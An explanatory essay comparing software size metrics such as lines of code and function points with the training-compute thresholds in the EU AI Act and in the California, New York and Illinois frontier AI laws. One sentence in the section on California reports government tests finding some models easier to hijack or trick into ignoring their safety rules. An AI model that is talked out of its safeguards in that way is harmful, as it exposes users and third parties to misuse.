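# What decades of software size metrics suggest about regulating AI by compute or parameter thresholds

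## What software size metrics and AI compute thresholds are

A software size metric measures how big a program is. The oldest and simplest is the line of code (LOC), meaning one line or one statement of program text, with KLOC for a thousand of them. Engineers have used size metrics since the 1960s to price projects, compare programmers and judge quality. AI models also have size metrics, and some recent laws use one called training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and its developer takes on extra duties. That figure is a compute threshold, a value of the metric above which a rule applies.

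People count lines of code and computing operations as proxies for things that are much harder to measure, such as what a program will cost or what a model could do if misused.

### Why programmers counted lines

By the late 1960s, according to *History of software metrics as a subject area*, software managers routinely measured productivity in lines of code (LOC) per programmer-month and quality in defects per thousand lines (KLOC). Dividing defects by size kept a large program from looking worse than a small one merely because it was large. Pricing also relied on size. Most models for estimating project effort calculate it from size, as *Key Software Metrics* explains, and the well-known ones of the 1970s and early 1980s measured size in lines or something close to lines.

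Lines of code were easy to count in the older languages because programmers typed each statement on its own punched card. The line count was the number of cards in the deck, as Sommerville points out in *Software productivity* (2008). Line counts became harder to compare as languages multiplied. A line of assembly language, which stands for roughly one machine instruction, does far less than a line of a high-level language, so two programs that do the same job can have very different line counts.

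Lines of code were also a poor basis for estimating cost early on, because managers want an estimate before there is any code to count. *Key Software Metrics* describes an experiment in which managers read the complete specifications of 16 projects and guessed how many lines each had taken. Their guesses missed the actual size by 64% on average, and only a quarter of the guesses were within 25% of it.

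Function points addressed both problems. Allan Albrecht of IBM published the idea in 1979, though Capers Jones, in *Read About the Universal Software Metric*, dates the invention to about 1975. A function point is a unit of program size based on what the program does for its user, regardless of the language it is written in. Gray (1999), in *Applicability of Metrology to Information Technology*, lists inputs, outputs, inquiries, files and links to other systems as the items to count, each weighted for complexity. Most of these are known from the specification, before coding starts. Gray repeats a figure of 5,000 function points for version 6.0 of Microsoft Word for Windows.

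In *Measuring Application Development and Maintenance*, Albrecht (1983) gave four purposes for the measure, none of which was ranking individual programmers: to find practices that help, to find practices that hurt, to support estimates, and to show productivity trends.

### Complexity, and a ten-line example

In *A Complexity Measure*, McCabe (1976) criticized line counts for a different reason. Some companies tried to keep their programs testable by limiting the length of each module, a self-contained piece of a program. IBM's limit was 50 lines, and the limit at TRW, a large American contractor, was two pages. McCabe described a 50-line program made up of 25 IF-THEN decisions in a row. It meets IBM's limit but has as many as 33.5 million (2^25) routes through it, of which testers would probably only ever try a few.

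His alternative, cyclomatic complexity, is the number of independent paths through a piece of code, which form a basic set that can be combined to build all the other paths. For ordinary code, this equals the number of decision points plus one. Here is a small Python function that calculates a delivery charge.

```python
def delivery_charge(weight, express, member):
    cost = 5
    if weight > 10:
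        cost = cost + 8
    if express:
        cost = cost * 2
    if member:
        cost = cost - 3
    print(cost)
    return cost
```

The function has ten lines, so its LOC is 10. It has three decisions, so its cyclomatic complexity is 3 + 1 = 4. McCabe's general formula gives the same answer. It uses a diagram in which every unbroken run of statements is a box and every possible step from one box to another is an arrow. The complexity is the number of arrows minus the number of boxes, plus two. This function has seven boxes and nine arrows, so its complexity is 9 − 7 + 2 = 4.

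Python allows each "if" to go on the same line as the statement it controls. Writing the function that way reduces LOC to 7, leaves complexity at 4, and doesn't change what the function does. Deleting the three "if" lines from the original instead, so that the arithmetic always runs, also reduces LOC to 7, but complexity falls to 1 and every customer pays 23. The line count is therefore the same for a harmless change of layout and for a broken program. Cyclomatic complexity does differ between the two, but a careless reader could take its drop for an improvement. Someone counting function points would not look at these lines. Three facts go in and a price comes back, which is one transaction for the user whether it takes ten lines or four hundred.

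In work from 1977, Maurice Halstead measured programs by counting operators, the symbols that perform an action, and operands, the names and values they act on. The line "cost = cost + 8" has two operators (= and +) and three operands (cost, cost and 8), so its length is 5. Four of those symbols are distinct, so its vocabulary is 4. Halstead's "volume" is length times the base-2 logarithm of vocabulary, here 5 × 2 = 10. Its advantage over LOC is that a dense line scores higher than a trivial one, while LOC counts each as 1.

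It is unclear whether either measure adds much to a plain line count. Shepperd concluded in *A critique of cyclomatic complexity as a software metric* that, for a large class of software, McCabe's number is only a stand-in for lines of code, and often a worse predictor.

### Parameters, FLOP and training compute

A current AI model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. Training exposes the model to data and gradually adjusts those numbers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations this takes. Most are floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions and multiplications, on numbers that a computer stores in a form of scientific notation. Article 3 of the AI Act defines floating-point operations more broadly than arithmetic, to include any mathematical operation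 or assignment involving such numbers.

FLOP measures a total number of operations and is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of an NVIDIA A100, a processor common in AI training a few years ago, with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second. Running at that speed for a week, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At the same rate, roughly a thousand of these chips would take a full year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Real training runs would need more chips or more time because they do not keep every chip at top speed.

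Training compute and parameter count are related but different measures. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples. A small model trained on a lot of data can therefore use as much compute as a larger one trained on less. The Commission chose compute partly because it could then set one threshold instead of two, though it calls compute an imperfect proxy.

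Regulators who worry about what models can do use a compute threshold mainly because the number is available early. In *Recital 111* of the AI Act (recitals give the reasons for an EU law), lawmakers accepted that the full range of a model's capabilities may become clear only after release. By then some remedies are no longer available, particularly if the developer has published the parameters for anyone to download. Lawmakers raised that case in *Recital 112*, where they also explained that a large training run needs so much planning, and so much hardware set aside in advance, that a developer can tell before training ends whether the model will cross the threshold.

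An analyst can count lines of code only after the software is written, as the managers with their 16 specifications found out. Training compute is closer to function points in this respect, because both can be worked out before the system exists.

A model's compute can be known early, but it is only indirectly related to risk. Heim and Koessler explain that compute correlates with how well a model predicts its data, which correlates with its capabilities, which correlate with risk, and that none of these correlations is perfect. They still defend compute thresholds, but only as an "initial filter" for choosing which models to examine more closely.

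### Four uses of a size number

People do four different things with size numbers, and a good deal depends on which one is going on.

| Use | In software | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Stating that a program runs to 40 KLOC | Stating that a model took 10^24 FLOP to train |
| Prediction | Estimating effort or defects from size | Estimating performance from compute, with fitted formulas called scaling laws |
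| Target for people | Judging programmers by lines per month | Not part of the threshold laws |
| Trigger for a rule | Splitting any module over 50 lines, or over complexity 10 | Extra duties for models over 10^25 FLOP |

Most of the familiar complaints about LOC concern its use as a target. Sommerville warns managers that if they judge engineers by such figures, the engineers may let quality slip in order to look productive, and that the programmer with the lower count may be the one whose code is more reliable and cheaper to maintain. Gray reports the objection that line counts penalise well-designed short programs, which applies only when the counts are used to judge performance. Other complaints apply to any use of LOC. For example, its dependence on programming language is a problem both for describing software and for setting bonuses.

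AI law uses training compute as a trigger, which creates different incentives from paying programmers by the line. A programmer paid that way gains from every extra line, while a developer who wants to avoid a compute threshold gains from reducing compute only if the model ends up under the threshold. Stories about padded code are therefore weak evidence about compute thresholds. The module limits are a closer precedent but get much less attention.

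Programmers on the projects McCabe advised had to calculate the complexity of each module and break up or redo any that came out above 10. He called 10 a reasonable limit "but not magical", and allowed an exception for code that merely picks one case from a long list. The EU threshold has an exception as well, since a developer can argue that a particular model does not present systemic risk despite its compute. Under the AI Act, the developer of a model above the threshold must notify the authorities, test the model and report on it but, unlike McCabe's programmers, does not have to get back under the limit.

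### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the general warning about attaching consequences to numbers. Charles Goodhart, a British economist then at the Bank of England, put it forward in 1975 when writing about monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the original wording, in which a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. In an interview quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*, Goodhart called it a throwaway line in a speech.

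Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that a regularity can be real and still depend on the institutions of the time, so the law's point is not to warn about false correlations. Lines per month might track useful output fairly well among programmers who don't know anyone is counting. Once a bonus depends on the count, the old data no longer reflect the conditions the programmers work under.

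The best-known version of Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about audit in British universities. Read literally, Strathern's wording covers only one of the four uses, and a defender of compute thresholds could reply that nobody has made compute a target. Goodhart's wording rules out that reply because he wrote about control, and a legal threshold is a form of control. We cannot tell from the law how fast the collapse will come or how far it will go. Judging that requires examining the particular number and how hard it is to change.

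### Product and input

Lines of code, function points and cyclomatic complexity measure a product, either the finished software or its specification, while training compute measures an input. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, describes training compute as the computational resources invested in developing a model. The closest software measures are programmer-months and budget, and any comparison with lines of code has to allow for that difference.

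Lines of code (LOC) are easier to change than training compute. Reformatting the delivery function reduced its LOC by three at no cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and about $70 million at 10^26, assuming an optimistic 2024 rental price and excluding staff and earlier experiments. A developer who trains with less compute and changes nothing else generally gets a weaker model.

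Training compute is harder to check than lines of code (LOC), though, because it measures an input rather than the product. Anyone with the source code can recount its lines, but a finished model contains no record of how many operations were used to train it. A regulator has to work out that number from records of chips and hours, or from the number of parameters and the amount of training data. Parameter count measures the product, as LOC does, since anyone who has the model can count its parameters.

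Measuring an input also doesn't show how well the developer used it. Two teams can use the same amount of compute and get models of quite different ability, just as two teams can work the same number of programmer-months and produce quite different software. Training compute also excludes inference, the stage when a trained model answers questions, even though a model can do more if its operator lets it compute for longer on each question. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of existing threshold rules, found that every rule attaches duties to training compute and none to inference.

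## Where the law now sets compute thresholds, and what crossing one does

The EU uses a threshold of 10^23 operations to identify general-purpose AI models and 10^25 to identify the most capable of them. California, New York and Illinois all set their threshold at 10^26. Each law also sets conditions about the model or the company behind it, and the duties that follow are mostly to test, document and report.

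### The EU's presumption at 10^25

Article 51 of the AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training compute serves as evidence of these capabilities, and the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission says it expects the bar for these capabilities to rise as the best models improve.

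Under Article 52 of the Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before the main training run starts, so a notice can be due before the model exists. In the notice, the developer gives the compute figure to two significant digits and explains how it worked it out.

A developer whose estimate falls below the threshold has to keep counting operations. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations, releases it, and a year later uses another 3 × 10^24 to improve it. The Commission treats later development by the same company as part of the same model. The total is now 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the threshold, so the company must notify the Commission about a model it released a year earlier.

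According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must also evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce any systemic risks. It must report serious incidents and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft. Developers who give their models away under open-source licences are exempt from some of the ordinary paperwork, unless the model is in the systemic-risk class. The Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

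A developer can contest the presumption by sending arguments with its notice. The burden of proof is on the developer, who can offer benchmark scores or, for a model still in training, forecasts of them. The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, so compute both triggers the presumption and serves as evidence when a developer contests it. The Commission does not accept the argument that good safeguards make a model safe, because in its view such a model still poses the risks, and the safeguards are part of how the developer complies.

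The duties also continue while the Commission considers the arguments, and a successful developer is free of them only from the day it hears the decision. This route could help a developer whose model is just over the threshold and well behind the leading models, but it offers very little to developers whose models are close to the leading ones.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The EU can therefore correct both kinds of mistake, but it can designate a small dangerous model only if somebody notices it.

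### 10^23 and the one-third rule

The 10^23 threshold comes from the Commission's guidelines, not the Act itself. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. It chose that number because it is the typical training compute for a model with a billion parameters, a size the Act's recitals mention.

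The EU requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

The Commission's own examples show that exceeding the compute threshold does not by itself make a model general-purpose. A model that only transcribes speech, trained with 10^24 operations, uses ten times the threshold and generates text, but it isn't general-purpose because it does one narrow job. A chess program trained with the same amount of compute is also too narrow, and it generates none of the listed kinds of output. A model below the threshold can still be general-purpose if it handles a wide range of tasks well. The guidelines do not bind developers or courts, although the Commission will base its enforcement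 on them.

Under the guidelines, a company that further trains someone else's model also becomes a provider, with its own duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 2 × 10^25, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses. The new provider has to document only its own changes. It must also notify the Commission if the original model had high-impact capabilities.

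Many developers do not publish their training compute, so the guidelines include a fallback. Freshfields, a law firm, explains that a company that cannot know or estimate the original model's compute should use a third of 10^25 as its limit if the model is in the systemic-risk class, and a third of 10^23 otherwise. A company's duties can therefore depend on what another company chose to disclose. A company that spends 5 × 10^24 operations modifying the same 6 × 10^25 model is well under the limit if it knows the original figure, but if it can't know or estimate it, the limit drops to about 3.3 × 10^24 and the company becomes a provider.

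### An American order and a Californian veto

The 10^26 threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. As Heim and Koessler describe it, companies had to tell the federal government about any model above the threshold that they were training or planning to train. They also had to report how they protected its parameters and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters above a separate threshold, measured in operations per second, had to report them whether or not anyone trained a model on them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

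No model on the market had crossed 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, sees no strong technical basis for that threshold, but state lawmakers kept it.

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), California's first attempt, a 2024 bill called SB 1047, used the same threshold of 10^26 operations but covered only models that also cost more than $100 million to produce. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large one. Other critics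 feared that the bill would go out of date because it had no way to add other metrics as the technology changed.

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold. In between, he convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The new bill followed their recommendations, according to the *SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025), prepared for a state assembly committee. The analysis describes SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch", with transparency as the main tool. Newsom's point about smaller models applies equally to SB 53, but crossing the threshold now has lighter consequences.

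### California's law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier models", which are models trained on broad data, designed for general output, adaptable to many tasks, and trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

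Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model, with basic facts such as the intended uses and any restrictions. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. It must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report serious dangers.

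Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, chooses safeguards and protects its models from theft. The company must review the framework every year, publish summaries of its risk assessments with each new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally. The company, not California, sets the safety standard in its framework, but the state can penalise the company up to $1 million per violation. These penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

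The compute and revenue tests together can produce results that look strange. An investor-funded start-up with $40 million in revenue could train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and owe only the light duties, while a company with billions in revenue owes nothing under this law if it stops at 9 × 10^25.

Under SB 53, unlike under the EU's rules, a developer over the threshold cannot argue that its model is an exception, and officials cannot designate a model below the threshold. The legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that models that come from smaller companies or are behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation might then be needed.

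The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that the latest models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, fell below the 10^26 threshold. Yet tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation indicated that they were far easier to hijack, or to trick into ignoring their safety rules, than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Government testers can therefore find a safety problem in a model below the legal threshold. This doesn't prove that the threshold is in the wrong place, because weak safeguards are not the same as dangerous capabilities.

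### New York and Illinois

New York's law is now nearly the same as California's. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026. The first version applied only to models whose computing cost at least $100 million, and it also covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. Maldonado reports that the amendment replaced both features with California's wording.

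New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now has the same 10^26 threshold and $500 million tier as California's law, and mostly the same duties. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A large frontier developer also needs a current disclosure statement on file before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts, so the requirement doesn't work as a safety licence. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

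Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, describes it as the first state AI law to require independent audits. The act copies the 10^26 threshold and the revenue tier, and takes its 72-hour deadline and penalties from New York. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

From 2028, a large frontier developer must publish its safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor examines the developer's internal controls and whether it has followed the law and its own framework, but doesn't have to judge whether the framework is strict enough. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

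The United States has no federal threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of these models. Congress spent part of 2026 arguing over where to set a national threshold.

### The case for compute as a first filter

Newsom, Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a rough guide to danger. Newsom concluded that a law should not rest on it, but Heim and Koessler defend it as an initial filter and list six features that make it suitable for that purpose.

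Training compute is useful for setting thresholds because it tracks risk, though loosely. It is a single number that a developer can easily calculate from the model's design or from hardware records. The developer can also estimate it before training begins, early enough to have strong security in place during the run. Outsiders can check it, because a cloud company can see how much computing a customer has used without seeing the customer's data or model design. A compute threshold is hard to evade, whereas a developer might change a benchmark score without changing the model much. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold excludes university groups and small firms.

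Critics mostly attack the first of these features, which Heim and Koessler themselves call the most important and perhaps the most controversial. The other five are about convenience, and they are useful only if the number is related to risk. The outside check is also incomplete, because a developer that owns its data centres has no cloud company observing it.

California's lawmakers seem to have reasoned similarly. SB 53 instructs the officials who review its definitions each year to favour simple ones that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify.

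Heim and Koessler also argue that the cruder the metric, the lighter and more reversible the duties should be. Crossing a compute threshold might oblige a developer to notify the government and test the model. The choice of costly safeguards should then depend on the test results, which indicate risk better than compute does. A law can require some precautions from the start, as long as the developer may drop them if they prove unnecessary. They think most AI rules should not depend on compute at all, because a model of any size can infringe copyright or invade someone's privacy.

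This answers part of Newsom's objection. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer has to do some testing and paperwork, and the tests can then show that the model is harmless. A dangerous model below the threshold is a harder problem, because nobody has to test it and the later stages can't correct the mistake. Heim and Koessler reply that other regulation partly covers such models. The EU can also designate them, but California, New York and Illinois would have to pass another law to cover them.

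### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A compute threshold applies to the amount of computation used to train a model. A capability threshold applies to what the model can do, such as give expert-level help with making a biological weapon, and someone has to test the model to find out. A risk threshold applies to how likely and how severe the expected harm from the model is, which depends partly on things outside the model, including who wants to misuse it and how well society could respond. Heim and Koessler consider capability and risk better guides than compute, but much harder to measure and not available early enough to use as a first filter.

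A model's risk can change while its training compute and capabilities stay the same. Imagine that a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, which puts it over every compute threshold now in law. Testers find that it gives real help with making a dangerous virus, so it crosses a capability threshold too. The risk stays fairly low while the company guards the parameters well and lets only a few vetted laboratories use the model, but it jumps if somebody steals the parameters.

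The laws mix these ideas, and the names they use can mislead. The EU's "systemic risk" class is based mainly on capability, which is presumed from compute, so safeguards do not get a model out of it. California's law uses compute and revenue to determine which developers it covers, and each large developer then sets its own capability thresholds in its framework.

California also defines "catastrophic risk", and New York and Illinois repeat its wording. It is a risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The definition gives numbers for the severity of the harm but describes its likelihood only as "foreseeable and material", so none of the three states has a numerical risk threshold.

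### The thresholds side by side

The EU's rules and California's already apply, while those of New York and Illinois start in January 2027.

| Law | Line (operations) | What else matters | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | 10^23, as non-binding guidance | Must generate language, or images or video from text, and handle a wide range of tasks | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | August 2025 |
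| EU, systemic risk | 10^25, as a presumption | Developer can contest it; Commission can designate models below it | Notify, evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | August 2025 (fines from August 2026) |
| California | 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million revenue | All: release report, incident reports within 15 days. Large: published safety framework | January 2026 |
| New York | 10^26 | Same revenue tier | As California, but incident reports within 72 hours. Large: disclosure statement | January 2027 |
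| Illinois | 10^26 | Same revenue tier | As New York. Large: yearly independent audit | January 2027 (framework and audit from 2028) |

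## How lines, function points and training operations are counted

*Software Size Measurement* (Park, 1992) is a guide to counting code, written for the Software Engineering Institute, a defence-funded centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Park warned that a bare statement such as "this project produced 163,000 instructions" can mislead by a factor of three or more. Often neither the person who reports the figure nor the person who receives it knows what it counts.

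### One program, seven sizes

A physical line is a line of text as it appears on the screen. A logical statement is one instruction, however many lines it takes up. The two counts can differ even in tiny programs, such as the delivery function below, now written in C and without the discount for members. Anything between /* and */ is a comment for human readers. The line that starts with #define is a directive, which makes the computer replace the word SURCHARGE with 8 before it translates the program.

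```c
#define SURCHARGE 8   /* for heavy parcels */

/* Price of one delivery */
int delivery_charge(int weight, int express)
{
    int cost = 5;

    if (weight > 10)
    {
        cost = cost + SURCHARGE;
    }
    if (express) cost = cost * 2;
    return cost;
}
```

| Counting rule | Size |
|---|---|
| Every physical line | 14 |
| Leave out blank lines | 12 |
| Leave out blank lines and lines with only a comment | 11 |
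| Leave out lines with only a brace as well | 7 |
| Logical statements, including declarations and the directive | 8 |
| Logical statements that do something when the program runs | 5 |
| Semicolons | 4 |

The largest count is three and a half times the smallest, and nobody has made a mistake.

Park lays out the same Pascal code in 15 physical lines and then in 10, but it has nine logical statements both times. He recommends running all code through an automatic formatter before counting it.

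Reformatting code doesn't change its number of logical statements, but logical statements are much harder to define than physical lines. Counting semicolons is unreliable because Pascal doesn't need one after the last statement in a block, and C also uses them inside the heading of a for loop. When Park asked two audiences how many logical statements are in "if A then B else C endif", their answers ranged from one to four.

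He also asked how many physical lines a short C program that prints a temperature table has, and the charted answers run from one to nine. One of the audiences was the users' group for COCOMO, a formula that estimates a project's cost from its size, so the members presumably thought they shared a definition of size.

Some of these arguments have no right answer. Many cost analysts ignore a line that contains only a brace, because it does the same job as white space. But programmers in other languages often put "begin" and "end" on their own lines and count them. Park had no statistical evidence for either side and leaned towards counting the braces, partly because the rule is simpler. For similar reasons, he advised organisations to start with physical lines and add logical statements only after fully working out the rules.

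### The Software Engineering Institute's checklist

Park wanted people to disclose how they had defined a line of code, and did not try to find the one correct definition. His two tests for a definition were whether somebody else would know exactly what the count includes and leaves out, and whether somebody else could repeat the count and get the same result.

His checklist describes code by nine attributes:

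- **Statement type:** an instruction that runs, a declaration, a directive, a comment or a blank line.
- **How produced:** written by a programmer, generated by a tool, translated from another language, copied, modified or removed.
- **Origin:** new, or taken from an earlier version, a commercial product or a library.
- **Usage:** part of the main product, or a supporting tool.
- **Delivery:** whether the customer receives it, and in what form.
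- **Functionality:** working code, or "dead" code that never runs.
- **Replications:** originals or copies.
- **Development status:** from planned through to fully tested.
- **Language:** with a separate count for each.

The person counting ticks "includes" or "excludes" for each possible value and attaches the completed form to the result. The values under an attribute must not overlap, or the same line could be counted twice. If a line contains two types of statement, a fixed ranking determines which type it counts as.

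Copied and generated code can affect the total far more than braces do. In a sample table in Park's guide, programmers wrote 70,387 of a project's 118,074 statements, copied 34,622 unchanged and modified 13,065. A manager measuring how much new code the team wrote would use 70,387, while someone planning to test the whole system needs 118,074. A code generator can widen the gap by turning a page of specification into thousands of lines.

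Once a team has settled its counting rules, software can apply them. NASA's *Source Lines Counter (SLiC) Version 4.0*, for example, counts logical statements in 22 programming languages. Two people who run the same counter with the same settings on the same code should get the same number. Getting everyone to use the same settings is harder. COSMIC's *How to measure software* says there are almost no agreed standards for line counts, though COSMIC promotes a rival measure and so has a reason to emphasise this.

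### A function point count, step by step

Counting function points takes more judgement than counting lines. *Key Software Metrics* describes the procedure. The counter lists the inputs, outputs, queries and files in the specification, rates each one as simple, average or complex according to how many pieces of data it involves, and looks up its weight.

Suppose a courier company wants a small pricing program. The weights below are the standard ones.

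| Item | Type | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk changes a price | Input | Average | 4 |
| The program prints a monthly report | Output | Average | 5 |
| A clerk enters a parcel's weight and gets a price | Query | Simple | 3 |
| The program keeps a table of prices | Master file | Simple | 7 |
| The program reads a customer list kept by another system | Interface file | Simple | 5 |

These add up to 24 unadjusted function points. The counter then rates 14 features of the whole system, such as how fast it must respond, from 0 to 5. The adjustment factor is 0.65 plus one hundredth of the total rating, so it ranges from 0.65 to 1.35. If the ratings add up to 30, the factor is 0.95 and the program's size is 24 × 0.95 = 22.8 function points.

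Another counter could reasonably get a different answer. If the company stores its surcharges separately from its basic prices, a counter could count them as one master file or two. A second simple file adds 7 points and raises the result by 29%. The price enquiry is also debatable. Under the current rules of the International Function Point Users Group, a transaction that calculates its answer is an output, worth 4 points, but the enquiry also resembles a query, worth 3, because an input produces an immediate answer.

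The final adjustment seems to add little, since *Key Software Metrics* reports that the unadjusted count often predicts effort just as well. There is also more than one kind of function point. The references in *Functional size measurement revisited* (2008) include separate international standards for four methods, and the standard for the Users Group's method covers only the unadjusted count.

### How far trained counters disagreed

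In early tests by Eberhard Rudolph in 1983 and by Graham Low and Ross Jeffery in 1990, people counted function points from the same written specifications, and their counts could differ from the average by around 30%. Low and Jeffery, who worked with experienced analysts in Australian organisations, found that counts agreed better within an organisation than between organisations, and that analysts who had counted function points before produced lower counts.

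Chris Kemerer, then at MIT, published a larger test in 1993, based on 27 business systems and more than 100 counts. Two analysts from the same organisation separately counted each system by the standard method, and their results typically differed by about 12%. Another pair counted it by a variant that starts from a diagram of the system's data. The correlation between the two methods was as high as 0.95, so both gave nearly the same ranking of the systems by size.

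Kemerer's result is better than the earlier ones, but the counters in each of his pairs worked for the same employer and probably shared its counting habits, so the result is weaker evidence of how closely two unconnected companies would agree. Disagreement can also be expensive, because some software contracts set prices by function point. At $500 a point, a 12% difference on a 1,000-point system is worth $60,000.

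In *Improving the reliability of function point measurement*, Kemerer and Porter (1992) surveyed current practice to find out why function point counts varied. They concluded that a fairly small number of rules had the most potential to change the result, so anyone writing a counting manual could concentrate on those.

### Six operations per parameter per token

Training a model is easier to count in one respect, because it repeats the same few steps an enormous number of times. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a "dense" model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. (Other models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those only the active parameters go into the formula.)

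We can follow a single parameter, w, through the processing of one token:

1. The computer multiplies an incoming number, x, by w and adds the result to a running total. That is two operations, and across the whole model these sums produce a prediction of the next token.
2. The computer compares the prediction with the real next token and sends the error back through the model. It multiplies the error by w and adds the result to another total, to work out how much the earlier parts of the model contributed. That is two more operations.
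3. It multiplies the error by x and adds the result to a third total, to work out how w itself should change. That is another two.

This makes six operations for each parameter and each token, so:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The formula leaves out part of attention, the step in which a model compares tokens with one another, because that part involves no parameters. The omitted work is usually small but grows with the length of the text. The formula also leaves out the updates to the parameters, which happen only once per large batch of tokens.

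Meta reports that it trained Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. This is nearly four times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a little over a third of California's threshold.

### Counting from the hardware

The other method needs no information about the model:

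training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' top speed that goes into useful arithmetic. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

Llama 3.1 405B is a good test because Meta published these figures too. It reported 30.84 million chip-hours on NVIDIA H100 processors, which peak at about 989 trillion operations per second, and utilisation of roughly 38% to 43%. At 40% utilisation, the total is 30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds per hour × 989 trillion operations per second × 0.4, or about 4.4 × 10^25 operations.

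That is 16% more than the other method gives. The chip-hours may include restarts and other work that the formula leaves out, and Meta gives its utilisation only as a range. I think the two results are close, given that they start from such different information. A 16% gap doesn't affect whether a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations exceeds the law's threshold of 10^25, but it could for a model estimated at 9 × 10^24.

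The European Commission's guidelines allow developers to use either method, and ask for an estimate within 30% of the true figure. A developer that estimates 9 × 10^24 operations could therefore be over the EU's threshold without knowing it. Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that there was no standard way to measure training compute, but thought the details were not critical because the compute used for the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, 30% is about ten weeks' growth, which matters little for following the trend but could matter to a company just below the threshold.

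### What belongs in the total

Both methods count the operations in a training run, but neither determines which runs belong to a model. Before comparing two developers' totals, we need to know how each handled five things.

Computers can store each number in a model with 16 bits or, less precisely, with 8. For a given model and dataset, the format doesn't change the operation count calculated from parameters and tokens. It matters a lot when people estimate the count from hardware, because chips process 8-bit numbers faster. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov puts the speedup from 8-bit numbers at about 2 times on older NVIDIA chips and 4.4 times on NVIDIA's Rubin chips.

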